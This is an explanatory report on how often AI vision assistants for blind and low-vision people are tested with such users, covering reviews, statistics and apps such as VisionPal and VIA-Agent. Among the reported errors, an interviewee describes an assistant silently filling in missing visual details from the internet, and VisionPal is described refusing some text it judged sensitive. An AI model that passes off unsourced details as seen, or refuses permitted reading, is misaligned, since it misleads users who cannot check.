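# Are AI vision assistants for blind people tested with blind people, and what does it mean for their reliability?

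## What are AI vision assistants, and what would it mean to test them with blind people?

AI vision assistants are phone apps, wearables and other portable devices that tell people who are blind or have low vision about their surroundings. They use computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. People typically use them to read a letter, find out what is in a tin, check whether a shirt is clean, or get an idea of an unfamiliar room. Developers commonly test these systems by running them on a set of stored images and comparing the output with known correct answers. This doesn't require blind participants, and Gamage, Do and colleagues (2023) found in *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?* that most published studies have none. Whether their absence matters depends on what happens between taking the photograph and making a decision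 based on the answer.

A blind woman who wants to know how much of a medicine to take might open an app and photograph the box with her phone. The phone reads out a short description. She asks for the dose and gets an answer.

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe how VisionPal works, an app they built that copies these steps from commercial products. The app sends the photograph to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken. The app also sends a written instruction to answer in one sentence and leave out whatever a blind person would already know. When the user asks a follow-up question, the app sends the same photograph again with the whole conversation so far, so every answer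 rests on one still image. If the dose is on the other side of the box, or under her thumb, no follow-up question will recover it, and the only good reply is that the photograph does not show it.

AI vision assistants sometimes give wrong answers about medicines. When 20 people used VisionPal for two weeks, its errors included medication dosages, such as confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which one respondent had asked an AI tool how to use a skin medicine that came in a tube. The answer was to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". A doubled strength on a box of tablets is harder to notice than this error because it sounds normal, whereas anyone holding a tube of cream can tell that it doesn't contain tablets.

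### Kinds of assistant and products now in use

Gamage and colleagues define an assistive smart device as any personal technology that uses computer vision to help someone understand their surroundings. They exclude equipment that stays in the home and devices that detect things only with ultrasound. The remaining kinds of device differ mainly in the output they give the user.

Text readers turn print into speech. Microsoft's Seeing AI, for example, reads books, restaurant menus, street signs and handwritten notes, according to Shaikh's *What's new with Seeing AI*. Object detectors name or locate things, usually from a fixed list of categories they were trained on, so they misname or fail to name objects outside the list. Obstacle detectors warn of things in the user's path, often with a tone or a vibration from a cane, belt or cap. Scene describers caption a whole photograph. Some devices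 instead magnify the image or raise its contrast, which helps only people who have some sight.

Question-answering apps built on vision-language models have blurred these boundaries, because one model can read, name, describe and answer follow-up questions. Seeing AI began as a captioning app and now uses such a model, as do Be My AI and Envision. The older captioning apps gave every user the same description of a given photograph, whereas the newer apps' answers depend on what the user asks. This makes them more useful but also harder to test, because users can ask any number of questions about a single photograph.

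Live-video assistants describe what a camera sees continuously, instead of describing a single photograph. Google launched one, Guided Vision in Gemini Live, on 1 October 2026. The user shares the phone's camera and hears descriptions as the view changes, along with directions such as to pan right, tilt down or step back when the view isn't good enough. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, says its uses include reading tiny labels and identifying appliance controls, but warns readers not to rely on it for navigation or obstacle detection, or in place of a white cane.

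Smart glasses are another place to put the camera. They leave the hands free, which is especially useful when one hand already holds a cane or a guide dog's harness. In *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision*, Meta advertises that its Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses describe surroundings, read text and identify objects, and that the wearer can also call a sighted volunteer through them.

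In late 2026, Be My AI was free inside the Be My Eyes app, which also connects blind people to sighted volunteers. The company's *The next evolution of accessibility* recommends Be My AI for labels, menus and documents, and offers human help for harder requests. Be My Eyes had passed one million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers by March 2026, its chief executive said in an interview reported in Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*. Microsoft still offered Seeing AI free on iPhones and Android phones, and Gizmodo's *Seeing AI* listing dates its last update to 5 January 2026. In June 2026, Meta opened a programme offering free glasses to more than 130,000 legally blind American veterans, as ChatAI's *Every Blind Veteran in America Can Now Get Ray-Ban Meta Glasses* (2026) reported. In August, Meta announced a donation of 15,000 pairs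 to the Irish charity Vision Ireland in *The Future is for Everyone* (2026).

The Dutch company Envision began selling AI glasses for blind people in 2020, and its app reached nearly a million people. In *All we had, as far as we could* (5 October 2026), its founders announced that development will stop on 31 December 2026 unless they find a partner. Online features will then wind down, on a date not yet set, and a last version of the app will keep working offline without updates or support. For someone who has built daily routines around the app, this matters as much as whether it misreads a label.

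### Who the users are

Blind and low-vision people include those with no sight, those who perceive only light, and those with partial sight that glasses do not correct. Gamage and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's figure of 2.2 billion people with a vision impairment, but that figure covers a much larger group, including many people who only need glasses. Envision's founders put the number of blind and low-vision people at 300 million.

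The 20 people who used VisionPal give an idea of the spread. Thirteen identified as blind and seven as having low vision, but the descriptions they gave of their own sight do not fall neatly into two groups. Several had no light perception. Others reported loss of central vision, loss of peripheral vision, night blindness or colour blindness, frequently in combination, and one person ticked light perception only, low vision, partial sight and legal blindness all at once. (Legal blindness is an administrative threshold. In the United States it means, roughly, sharpness of 20/200 or worse in the better eye with correction, or a visual field of 20 degrees or less, so many legally blind people can see something.)

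These differences change what a person needs from an assistant. Someone who has lost central vision may walk down a street without trouble but be unable to read a label, while someone with only a narrow central field may read the label but miss the open cupboard door beside it. People with night blindness may need more help in the dark. So a test with five people who have no sight is weak evidence about users with partial sight, who may use the same app with the screen enlarged and look at the photograph themselves.

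Reading text is the most common use of AI description. Hanuschock and Silverman studied 290 blind and low-vision users, of whom 93 per cent used it for this purpose and about three quarters used it for photographs, for scenes or for details such as the contents of a can. Half used it at least once a day.

Most of these users can't catch an error with a quick glance, as a sighted person can, but they have other checks. They can feel whether a printer has braille markings, which VisionPal wrongly said one participant's printer had. They can also rely on smell, memory and whether the answer is plausible, or ask somebody, though avoiding the need to ask is often why they have the app. Sometimes only another person looking can catch the error. When a participant with partial sight asked about blue mould on his cheese, VisionPal said none was visible, but a friend standing nearby saw the mould.

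In the survey, 21 per cent of blind and low-vision users reported that a mistake by the AI had harmed them, compared with 9 per cent of sighted users, disabled or not. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this is because blind users often cannot confirm the answer by looking, and because some use the tools for more serious tasks, such as tax forms and medicine. The survey data cannot separate the effects of these two causes. They also include only mistakes that people discovered, so they probably understate the harm among those least able to check.

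### When and how blind people can take part

"Tested with blind people" can describe very different arrangements. One way to sort them is by stage.

In requirement gathering, the first step, researchers find out which tasks a system should do, and under what conditions, before anyone builds it. Gamage and colleagues describe a study in which Golubova and colleagues gave people recording glasses to switch on whenever they would have wanted a perfect sight aid. Package labels, signs and medicines were among the most common situations. Requirement gathering is part of the wider design stage, which covers everything before the test of the finished prototype, including the choice of task, the first ideas and the early versions. At this stage, VisionPal's makers tried their one-sentence instruction with two blind or low-vision people to see whether the descriptions gave enough context for a follow-up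 question.

At the evaluation stage, somebody tests the prototype or product, with or without participants. The test can be a comparison of the system's answers with stored ones, a laboratory session in which a blind volunteer works through set tasks, or a field study in which people use the system in their daily lives. In the VisionPal field study, participants took 551 photographs over two weeks, mostly at home but also at work, in airports and at the gym.

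A person's role matters as well as the stage. Interviewees describe what they need. Gamage and colleagues, for example, asked 24 blind and low-vision people for the five tasks they most wanted help with. Testers try something that already exists. Photographers supply pictures that developers later use to train or score a model. Their pictures bring real blur and framing into the test, but they have no say in what counts as a good answer. Co-designers help decide what gets built or asked, as 19 disability organisations did when they helped shape the questions in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey.

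Finally, blind people can be the researchers or developers. Saqib Shaikh, the engineer who has led Seeing AI at Microsoft, is blind. So is the Egyptian developer of ScribeMe, a description app for phones and Meta glasses. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) reports that thousands of people in 140 countries are using it. A blind developer notices problems that a sighted team would not think to check. But one developer has only one kind of vision loss and knows the product too well to represent a beginner, so the product still needs outside testers.

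Companies rarely explain in their announcements how blind people were involved in testing. Google says that it developed Guided Vision with Aira, a service that connects blind people to sighted agents, and with more than 1,000 members of Aira's network of testers. That is a large number for the field, but the number alone doesn't show whether those people chose the tasks, tried early versions or only used a nearly finished product, or what Google changed in response.

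### Reliability, and the difference between a right answer and a finished task

Reliability here means how dependably users get information that is correct and safe to act on, in their own conditions and for their own tasks. The definition is about the user rather than the model. For example, a user may take a photograph without seeing the screen, in whatever light the kitchen has. One totally blind respondent to the foundation's survey kept getting messages that there was too little light and wanted the phone to turn on its own torch.

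Users' own tasks are whatever they do with a system, including things its makers advise against. The researchers told VisionPal's users not to make critical decisions based only on the AI's answers, but one of them tried it on a pedestrian crossing light.

To judge whether replies were correct, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues first asked whether the photograph held enough evidence to answer the question. A photograph can show whether a cat is asleep, for example, but not what the cat feels. They then sorted the replies to answerable questions into seven groups: correct, partially correct (something missing, nothing false), partially incorrect (true and false mixed), incorrect, abstained (the system stated that it could not answer), no response because of a technical failure, and ignored. The worst false statements are hallucinations, which are claims for which the image gives no evidence.

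None of these labels shows whether a reply is safe to act on. A reply that gives the number of tablets but omits the warning against taking them with alcohol would count as partially correct, and could do more harm than an obvious error. Abstaining is right when the photograph does not show the dose, but it is a failure when the dose is legible. VisionPal declined to read some text that the model treated as sensitive, yet it read out one participant's salary letter in full.

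An app's output can also be correct without giving users the information they need. One participant photographed the bulletin board in her office break room to learn what was on it. The app correctly identified flyers, notifications and a map, but at that distance it could not read the text, which her colleagues could take in at a glance. Another participant eventually got her information but compared the process to "pulling teeth". *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that University of Maryland researchers found a similar problem in Be My AI, which often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific detail they need. The same problem could occur with the medicine box, where "200 mg" may be an accurate reading of the strength printed on the front but doesn't help someone who wanted to know how many tablets to take.

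Inaccurate answers are occasionally helpful. A man on a plane asked about the order of the buttons above his seat and got an inaccurate answer, but it helped him start making sense of the panel. An evaluator therefore has to know what the person was trying to do to judge whether a use succeeded. The VisionPal researchers asked participants about their goal after each use, but 141 of the 551 entries had no stated goal.

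## How often do studies include blind and low-vision participants?

About five in six published studies of AI vision assistants have no blind or low-vision participants. This estimate comes from two reviews, based on separate searches of the research literature, with almost the same result. In other reviews, anywhere from about a quarter to almost two thirds of studies included blind or low-vision participants, but those reviews cover other kinds of technology, and the reviewers also differed in where they looked for papers and what they counted.

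### Two counts of about one in six

Gamage and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Scopus, Web of Science and PubMed for papers published between the start of 2020 and 15 July 2022 that involved a technology, a visual impairment and a task such as recognition or captioning. A trial search covering five years had returned more than 30,000 papers. The researchers kept a paper if it used computer vision to understand the user's immediate surroundings and stated that it aimed to help blind or low-vision people.

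The researchers fixed two problems with their search. Google Scholar treats an asterisk inside a quoted phrase as a whole missing word, not as a missing word ending, so a search for "image enhanc*" could miss papers on "image enhancing". They had also left out the term "smart glasses". These fixes added 169 papers, about a quarter of the final 646, which they selected from more than 16,000 search results. One researcher did most of the selection and consulted the others on unclear cases.

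Of the 646 papers, 105 (16 per cent) had blind or low-vision participants at some stage. Gamage and colleagues also write that 82 per cent had none, which would mean that about 116 papers had participants, not 105. The share is therefore either 16 or 18 per cent, and the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

The other count comes from *Reporting Risks in AI-Based Assistive Technology Research* (Ahmadi, Lewis and Sukhai, 2024), which mainly examined whether researchers report how their systems fail but also recorded who tested those systems. Ahmadi and colleagues searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library for papers from 2017 to 2022 and found 648 that appeared to present an AI-based technology for people with visual impairments. They did not require the technology to use a camera, so their search was broader than that of Gamage and colleagues.

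Ahmadi and colleagues could not feasibly read all 648 papers, so they drew 100 at random, in two batches of 50, to see whether the batches gave similar results. Of the 100 papers, 85 showed a working system or at least examples of its output, 27 reported trying the system with people, and 16 included anyone with sight loss, eight in each batch. The researchers deliberately set a low bar, counting a paper even if only one blind person had tried the system.

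The review incorrectly states that five papers had a human study without any participant from the sight-loss community. The correct number is 11 (27 minus 16). The figure of five may come from the second batch alone (13 minus 8).

The proportion in a sample of 100 papers may differ from the proportion among all the papers it was drawn from. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of size n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 16 out of 100 is √(0.16 × 0.84 / 100), or about 3.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 23 per cent. Wilson's method, more accurate for proportions far from one half, gives 10 to 24 per cent. The result from Gamage and colleagues, whether 16 or 18 per cent, is well inside that range.

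This agreement is good evidence, though weaker than two fully independent results would be. Both reviews cover 2020 to mid-2022 and both teams searched Scopus, so they probably counted some of the same papers. The interval is also wide enough to include both 11 and 23 per cent. But either count would be very hard to reconcile with a third or a half of studies having blind or low-vision participants.

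Both counts cover only published research, so they leave out any testing that companies do but don't publish. They also depend on what researchers reported, and a team might have asked a blind colleague for advice without mentioning it. Ahmadi and colleagues found that papers with a human study clearly reported it, so their count probably didn't miss many formal tests.

### How the denominator changes the answer

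The same 16 papers give a participation rate of 16, 19 or 59 per cent, depending on which papers it is calculated from. They are 16 per cent of all 100 papers in the sample. Ahmadi and colleagues prefer to divide by the 85 papers with a working system, which gives 19 per cent. This is fairer to researchers who had only a proposal, since participants can't test a device that hasn't been built. Dividing by the 27 papers with a human study gives 59 per cent.

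The 16 per cent figure is the right one for judging how likely it is that a blind person has tried the system in a given paper. The 59 per cent figure shows that researchers who test with people at all usually include at least one person with sight loss. Even if it is quoted accurately in a press release, it could lead readers to think that most systems have had such a test.

Of the 84 papers without a blind or low-vision participant, 58 had a working system but reported no test with anyone. Another 15 had no working system to test. The other 11 had a study with only sighted people, some of them blindfolded, so recruiting sighted people instead of blind people accounts for a fairly small share of these papers.

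A stricter definition of participation would lower the rates further. A later review of navigation aids includes a study with four participants, only one of whom was visually impaired. That study counts as much as one with 20 blind and partially sighted people.

### Newer reviews of navigation aids

Both main counts stop in 2022, before apps built on vision-language models came into wide use. Of the 646 papers that Gamage and colleagues found, 231 were about detecting and locating objects and 101 about detecting obstacles. Only 13, or 2 per cent, involved a device that users could ask questions, as people do with Be My AI or Seeing AI today. The one-in-six figure therefore applies mostly to an older kind of system.

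Two reviews published in 2026 cover more recent work, though both are about navigation. In *Navigation Solutions for Blind and Visually Impaired Persons*, Belli, Barsocchi and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus in July 2024 for journal articles published since 2020 whose titles mentioned navigation or position as well as blindness or impairment. They kept 75 of the 137 articles they found. One author analysed each article and another checked the analysis.

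Belli and colleagues found that about 39 per cent of the studies involved blind or visually impaired people in the design phase, for instance through interviews or focus groups. That is more than double the share that Gamage and colleagues found for participation at any stage. The choice of papers may explain part of the difference. Belli and colleagues left out conference papers to focus on mature and complete work, and papers that name blind people in their titles may be more likely to come from teams that have had contact with blind people.

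They also report that 44 per cent of the studies included usability tests, but they counted tests with blindfolded participants too. The share that included tests with blind or low-vision people could therefore be anything up to 44 per cent.

*From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, November 2026) surveys 108 studies. That total is not a suitable base for a percentage, because it includes other reviews and papers on recognising tomatoes and strawberries, whose methods for shrinking an AI model also work on a phone or a cane. The researchers instead examined user testing in 22 systems that they considered representative. Five of these (23 per cent) had tests with confirmed blind or low-vision participants. A sixth had a trial with one person whose sight the original paper does not describe.

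This count is weaker than the two earlier ones. The researchers chose the 22 systems themselves, and even a random sample of that size would give a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 43 per cent. They identified user studies by searching each paper for keywords, so they could have missed one described in unusual words. Three of the 22 systems have no camera and rely on ultrasonic or similar sensors, so they would not count as AI vision assistants.

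Of the 14 listed systems published since 2023, two had confirmed blind or low-vision participants, compared with three of the eight older ones. These numbers are far too small to establish a decline, but they show no sign of improvement.

Zandi and colleagues also call it a "structural irony" that, in the earlier survey, 92.7 per cent of the systems "are described as human-centered wearable systems" although only 39 per cent involved blind or low-vision people in the initial design. This is a misreading, because Belli and colleagues used "human-centered" for systems that do not employ a robot companion. The 92.7 per cent therefore does not measure how much attention anyone paid to users, though the 39 per cent figure is unaffected. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of papers out of 75, so Belli and colleagues apparently calculated them from a smaller set.)

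None of the 22 systems in the newer list is described as running on a vision-language model, so a rate for navigation aids may not apply to apps that read labels and answer questions. The VisionPal field study shows that some researchers do test such apps with their intended users, but one study can't show how common this is.

### Why some fields have higher rates

Participation is much more common in research on touch graphics, such as raised maps, 3D-printed models and diagrams that speak when someone touches them. Reviewing work from 2010 to mid-2020, Butler, Holloway and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Developments in Touch-Based Accessible Graphics*, found blind or low-vision participants in 184 papers, or 62.8 per cent. (They give the total as 292 papers, but their percentages and tables work out only with 293.)

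This is partly because of where the reviewers looked. Butler and colleagues checked every paper from a set of conferences and journals with a known interest in assistive technology, then added the first 100 results of a Google Scholar search. Peer reviewers and readers at these venues expect user studies. At CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, 80 per cent of the touch-graphics papers had blind or low-vision participants. Outside the four venues that published most of this work, the share was 56 per cent.

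The rate also depends on the length of the paper. Posters, demonstrations and short papers often present early work and have little room for a user study. When Butler and colleagues counted only full papers, the overall rate rose from 62.8 to 73 per cent, and at CHI it was 17 of 18 papers. Gamage and colleagues give no separate figure for full papers, so it is fairer to compare their 16 per cent with the 62.8 per cent for papers of all lengths.

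But 56 per cent is still more than three times 16 per cent, so the venue can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that some tools are easier to test without users. Researchers can quickly score an object detector on labelled photographs and publish the result, but they need people to test a raised map because what matters is whether someone can understand it by touch. Gamage and colleagues similarly explain the shortage of question-answering systems in their review by saying that many of the studies focused on how well the algorithm performed rather than how people interacted with it.

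Aids that use motion sensors fall between the two. These sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and are used in smart canes, indoor navigation apps and a waist-worn phone that warns blind swimmers when they are near the end of the lane. *Inertial Measurement Unit Sensors in Assistive Technologies for Visually Impaired People* (Reyes Leiva, Jaén-Vargas and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 articles from the five years up to December 2020. Six only measured how physically active visually impaired people were. Of the other 34, 11 (32 per cent) included visually impaired people in their tests.

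The better count is 11 of 34 papers, which excludes the six activity studies. All six had visually impaired participants by design, because the researchers were studying people's habits and had no new aid to test. Including them would raise the count to 17 of 40, or 43 per cent, and make developers look more willing to involve users than they were. With so few papers, the 95 per cent interval for 11 of 34 runs from 19 to 49 per cent.

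The conclusion of this review contradicts its results. Reyes Leiva and colleagues conclude that most authors used blindfolded people in place of blind people. But by their own count, 11 of the 34 studies had visually impaired participants, three used blindfolded volunteers, and one used both. More than half reported neither, even though the review's criteria for choosing articles mention experiments with visually impaired or blindfolded volunteers.

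| Review | Technology | Years covered | Studies with blind or low-vision participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamage and colleagues | Portable devices using computer vision | 2020 to July 2022 | 105 of 646 (16%) |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Any AI-based aid | 2017 to 2022 | 16 of 100 (16%) |
| Zandi and colleagues | Selected navigation aids | 2016 to 2026 | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Reyes Leiva and colleagues | Aids with motion sensors | Five years to December 2020 | 11 of 34 (32%) |
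| Butler and colleagues | Touch graphics | 2010 to mid-2020 | 184 of 293 (63%) |

The top two rows are the best evidence about AI vision assistants because they cover the most similar technology and the most papers. Researchers sometimes explain the lack of blind participants by how hard they are to recruit. The higher rates further down suggest that this may not fully explain it, since recruitment is no easier for researchers who make raised maps.

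### Users missing from the studies that do have participants

People with low vision are under-represented even in fields with high participation. In the touch-graphics review, about 51 per cent of papers included blind people in the evaluation, but only 20 per cent included people with low vision. The evaluations had 1,516 blind participants and 296 with low vision, or about five to one. But Zandi and colleagues cite an estimate of 43 million blind people worldwide and 295 million with moderate to severe visual impairment, or about seven for every blind person.

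Focusing on blind participants rather than people with low vision has some justification in studies of touch graphics. Butler and colleagues suggest that researchers may consider these graphics more important for people who can't see at all, and that blind participants provide a stricter test of them. The argument is weaker for a phone app meant for both groups.

Navigation research shows a similar imbalance. Vozna, Buzzi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 papers from 2015 to 2025 in *Tools and applications to assist visually impaired people in navigation and orientation* and found that most systems were for blind users with no remaining sight. Only a minority addressed people with low vision or distinguished between people born blind and people who lost their sight later. That distinction can affect which descriptions are useful. Someone who lost their sight at 50 may know what "a rust-coloured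 sofa" looks like, while someone blind from birth has learnt about colours only from other people.

Researchers who set out to include people with low vision can still end up with participants from only part of the range of low vision. Gamage and colleagues interviewed 24 people, ten of whom had low vision. Only three of those ten wanted a device to give them visual output, such as an enhanced image. The researchers were surprised, and suggest this may be because most of the ten had only light perception or a worsening condition. One participant said he didn't want to rely on a visual aid because he knew his sight would deteriorate. People with stable, usable partial sight might well have answered differently.

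The participation counts don't show whether studies included other groups, such as people with cerebral visual impairment. The touch-graphics review sorts users into blind and low-vision, and the other counts use a single category. Cerebral visual impairment is caused by how the brain processes what the eyes take in, and the eyes themselves may be healthy. A person with this condition might easily see a cup on an empty table but fail to find it on a cluttered one. Magnifying the image would not necessarily help, and a long description of everything on the table could make the problem worse.

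Deafblind people are probably rare among the participants too. Belli and colleagues found that navigation systems most often gave information through sound, and many used only sound. People who cannot hear the output cannot test those systems, and the developers may never learn that the systems exclude them.

The participation counts also aren't broken down by age or country, though both matter. According to Zandi and colleagues, most blind and low-vision people are older adults, who may find a new interface harder to learn, and many live in places with few resources.

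The choice of country can affect which tasks participants consider important. In interviews by Gamage and colleagues, participants rated currency detection as unimportant, although researchers had published 25 papers on it. Most of these participants lived in Australia, where people mostly pay without cash and blind people can tell the banknotes apart by touch. Gamage and colleagues warn that people who depend on cash, in countries where the notes feel alike, might rank the task very differently.

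Researchers rarely discuss such limits in their papers. Ahmadi and colleagues found that only four of the 27 papers with a human study discussed anything that might make the study less valid, such as the participants' ages or the lighting during the test. In one of the four, Easley and Rahman wrote that they could improve their study by recruiting people who differed more in level of vision, age, gender and experience.

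## At what stage do blind people enter the research, and does it change what is built?

When blind and low-vision people take part in this research, they usually join only once there is a prototype to try. Of the 646 papers that Gamage and colleagues reviewed, only 38 (6 per cent) involved them in the design stage. Those 38 are roughly a third of the papers that had blind or low-vision participants, and the other two-thirds involved them only in evaluation.

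A late test can still improve a product, but it can't easily change the product's purpose. A blind person testing a finished banknote reader might report that it is slow or hard to aim. But if she would rather have had help with paper forms, the team has already spent its budget on the banknote reader. Engineers call checking that a system meets its specification verification. Checking that it meets its users' needs is called validation, and it costs much less before building starts.

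### Projects that call themselves user-centred

Teams that say they follow user-centred design ought to involve users earlier. An international standard, ISO 9241-210, sets out six principles for this approach, including starting from an explicit understanding of the users, their tasks and their surroundings, and involving users throughout. Ortiz-Escobar, Chavarria and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the implementation of user-centred design standards on assistive technology*, checked 24 papers from 2012 to early 2022 against these principles. The papers covered many kinds of technology for visually impaired people, including camera-based aids, video games and a spreadsheet reader.

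All 24 teams involved visually impaired people at some point, but eight brought them in only for tests. The same eight also failed the principle about understanding users, tasks and surroundings. Presumably a team that doesn't meet its users until the test has few other ways to find out how they live. (The figure of eight comes from the reviewers' paper-by-paper assessment. Elsewhere they name only five such papers, and they also give the share as 35.71 per cent, which would be ten papers out of 28.)

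In one of the eight, Mascetti and colleagues built a phone app that recognises traffic lights at pedestrian crossings, then tested it with two blind people and two people with low vision. They found that participants did not want to hold a phone in one hand and a cane in the other, a problem that more accurate recognition would not solve. They could have learned this by asking cane users before writing any code.

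Teams that consult blind people early in the design don't always test the result with them. Ntakolia and colleagues involved visually impaired people in designing a guide to outdoor cultural sites, then tested its usability only with blindfolded sighted people.

Even research that describes itself as participatory often starts from a finished proposal. *Progress Through Engagement*, a review of 12 participatory studies on vision impairment, found that the most common method, used in eight of them, was to ask people for feedback on something the researchers had already developed. In six, participants helped to set the research priorities and methods. (Some studies did both.)

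### Do researchers work on the tasks people want?

Gamage and colleagues tested this with their 24 interviewees. They first asked each person for their top five tasks, without revealing what researchers had studied, and then asked the group to rate the 72 tasks in the 646 papers. Each person rated only 18 tasks, to keep the interviews to about an hour, so six people rated each task. A rating of "not useful" counted as one point and "invaluable" as four, so each task's total could range from 6 to 24.

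They then calculated the correlation, r, between each task's total and the number of papers about it. An r close to 1 would mean that researchers had published most on the tasks people valued most, and an r close to 0 would mean there was no relation. They repeated the calculation for three groups of papers, divided by when blind or low-vision people took part.

| Papers counted | r | p | 95% interval for r |
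|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | .14 | .24 | −.09 to .36 |
| No blind or low-vision participants | .13 | .28 | −.10 to .35 |
| Participants in evaluation only | .16 | .18 | −.07 to .38 |
| Participants in the design stage | .27 | .02 | .04 to .47 |

The p column gives the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if usefulness and number of papers were unrelated. Gamage and colleagues do not give the intervals, which were calculated using Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.12 for 72 tasks. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, which is only 2 per cent for all papers together.

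Help with filling in paper forms tied for the highest score. Five of the six people who rated it called it invaluable and the sixth called it very useful, but only one research group had worked on it. That group was probably Feiz and colleagues, whose paper on PaperPal, a form-filling assistant, is among the 24 that Ortiz-Escobar and colleagues checked. Before their final study, Feiz and colleagues ran a Wizard of Oz pilot, in which eight blind people tried the device while a human imitated it. This technique lets people react to a design before it is built.

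Terrain detection and pedestrian detection were popular with researchers but not with interviewees. One person could feel the terrain underfoot. Guide-dog users said their dogs already steer around pedestrians, and others said they could hear or sense people coming. Researchers' and interviewees' interests differed most on currency detection, though that may be partly because most of the interviewees lived in Australia.

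Sometimes researchers choose a useful task but misunderstand why people want it. One team had developed a system to detect animal waste so that blind people could avoid stepping in it. Two of the six people who rated this task said they would mainly use it to find and pick up their own guide dog's waste. For that purpose, the system has to guide a hand to the right spot, not just warn that something is ahead.

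Despite the low correlation, researchers did study people's main needs. Text recognition was the task that interviewees named most often, and 89 papers addressed it. Obstacle detection, also heavily studied, was the most common first choice. Researchers don't need interviews to know that text recognition that works in dim light would be useful, which is a fair argument against requiring early involvement of blind people in every technical paper.

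The most studied task was general object detection. Most of these systems take their list of objects from public image collections such as COCO and ImageNet, whether or not those objects matter to the user. Researchers may therefore have chosen this task more because labelled images were available than because they thought users needed it.

The correlation also leaves out tasks that no researcher had studied. Interviewees asked for help finding an empty seat, sorting items and checking their own appearance, none of which was on the list of 72 tasks. Including them would probably have lowered the correlation further.

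### Is early involvement the reason for the difference?

Gamage and colleagues call the correlation for papers with design-stage involvement "significantly higher" than the other two, but their figures don't establish this. The correlation of .27 is significantly different from zero and the correlation of .13 is not, but that doesn't show that the two are significantly different from each other. The two intervals overlap for most of their length, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference.

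Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because both correlations use the same usefulness ratings and so share some errors. A direct test would also need the correlation between the two sets of paper counts, which Gamage and colleagues don't report. If the two sets were unrelated, a standard test for correlations that share a variable would give a p-value of about .4. The difference would be significant at the usual .05 level only if the two sets had a correlation above about .8. A correlation that high is possible, since a few tasks are popular everywhere, but nobody has shown it.

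The correlations are also based on little data. Six people are too few to measure how useful a task is to blind people in general, and each group of six rated a different set of tasks, so one generous group would have raised the scores of all its 18 tasks. The design-stage correlation uses only 38 papers spread over 72 tasks, so many tasks probably had no such paper, and a few popular tasks could account for the result. However, random errors in the ratings tend to pull all the correlations towards zero, so the true relationships may be stronger than they appear.

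Even if the difference is real, early involvement may not have caused it. Teams that already care about practical needs may be more likely to consult people and to pick useful tasks. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that correlation may not mean causation, and that involving people does not guarantee a device that the community finds useful. Even taken at face value, an r of .27 leaves 93 per cent of the variation unexplained.

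Evidence from navigation aids is mixed too. Belli and colleagues reviewed 75 systems and found that about half required training before use. Teams that had interviewed users or held focus groups were more likely to produce a system that people could use without training. But when the reviewers rated how close each system was to being a working product, none reached the top third of the scale, which is for complete systems tested in real conditions. Zandi and colleagues say this is mainly because users weren't involved early. That can't be the only reason, because the systems whose designers consulted users didn't reach that level either.

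Some arguments for involving blind people early don't depend on whether it leads to better products. Disability advocates use the slogan "nothing about us without us" to argue that disabled people should have a say in technology intended for them. In a 2001 study that Gamage and colleagues cite, Duckett and Pratt found that blind and low-vision people wanted to be consulted more about research and to have more control over it.

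### How interviews changed one assistant

Individual projects give clearer evidence that early conversations change designs, because readers can trace a complaint to a feature. In *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 blind and low-vision people before developing VIA-Agent, a phone app that answers spoken questions about live video. Thirteen interviewees had trouble with the last few metres of a journey. One said her navigation app announces her arrival when there are 20 shops around her. Ten said delays were a serious problem on the move. All seven who had used AI assistants complained of unreliable answers, and one said hers filled in missing visual details with material from the internet without notifying her.

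The researchers concluded that current assistants work as if the user could glance at the scene to pick out what matters and check the answer. They call this "sighted-default bias", and they designed VIA-Agent to avoid it in three ways:

- To prevent long descriptions, they limited replies to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and instructed the model to restate the user's goal to itself before answering.
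- To prevent false confidence, they had the model sort its claims by how certain they were. It states the most certain ones plainly, hedges less certain ones if they are important, and leaves out the rest.
- To reduce delays, they replaced an early version that worked by request and response, and took more than 15 seconds per turn, with one that streams video continuously.

Two blind or low-vision people then tried successive versions while the researchers adjusted the instructions.

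In the final test, nine blind and low-vision people used VIA-Agent and two existing assistants, including Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese assistant that also handles live video, to find places and objects. Participants took 91.7 seconds on average with VIA-Agent and 116.7 with Doubao. They succeeded in 88.9 per cent of trials with VIA-Agent and 80.3 per cent with Doubao, but this difference in success rates was not statistically significant.

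This comparison can't isolate the effect of the interviews, because the two apps differ in many ways. Zhao and colleagues ran a better test by removing one feature at a time on a cluttered indoor route. Without the rules for short, focused replies, the average time rose from 96 to 132 seconds. Without the rules about certainty, it rose to 127 seconds, and users' trust fell from 6.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. So the features that grew out of the complaints seem to have helped, though a team might have thought of keeping answers short without interviewing anyone.

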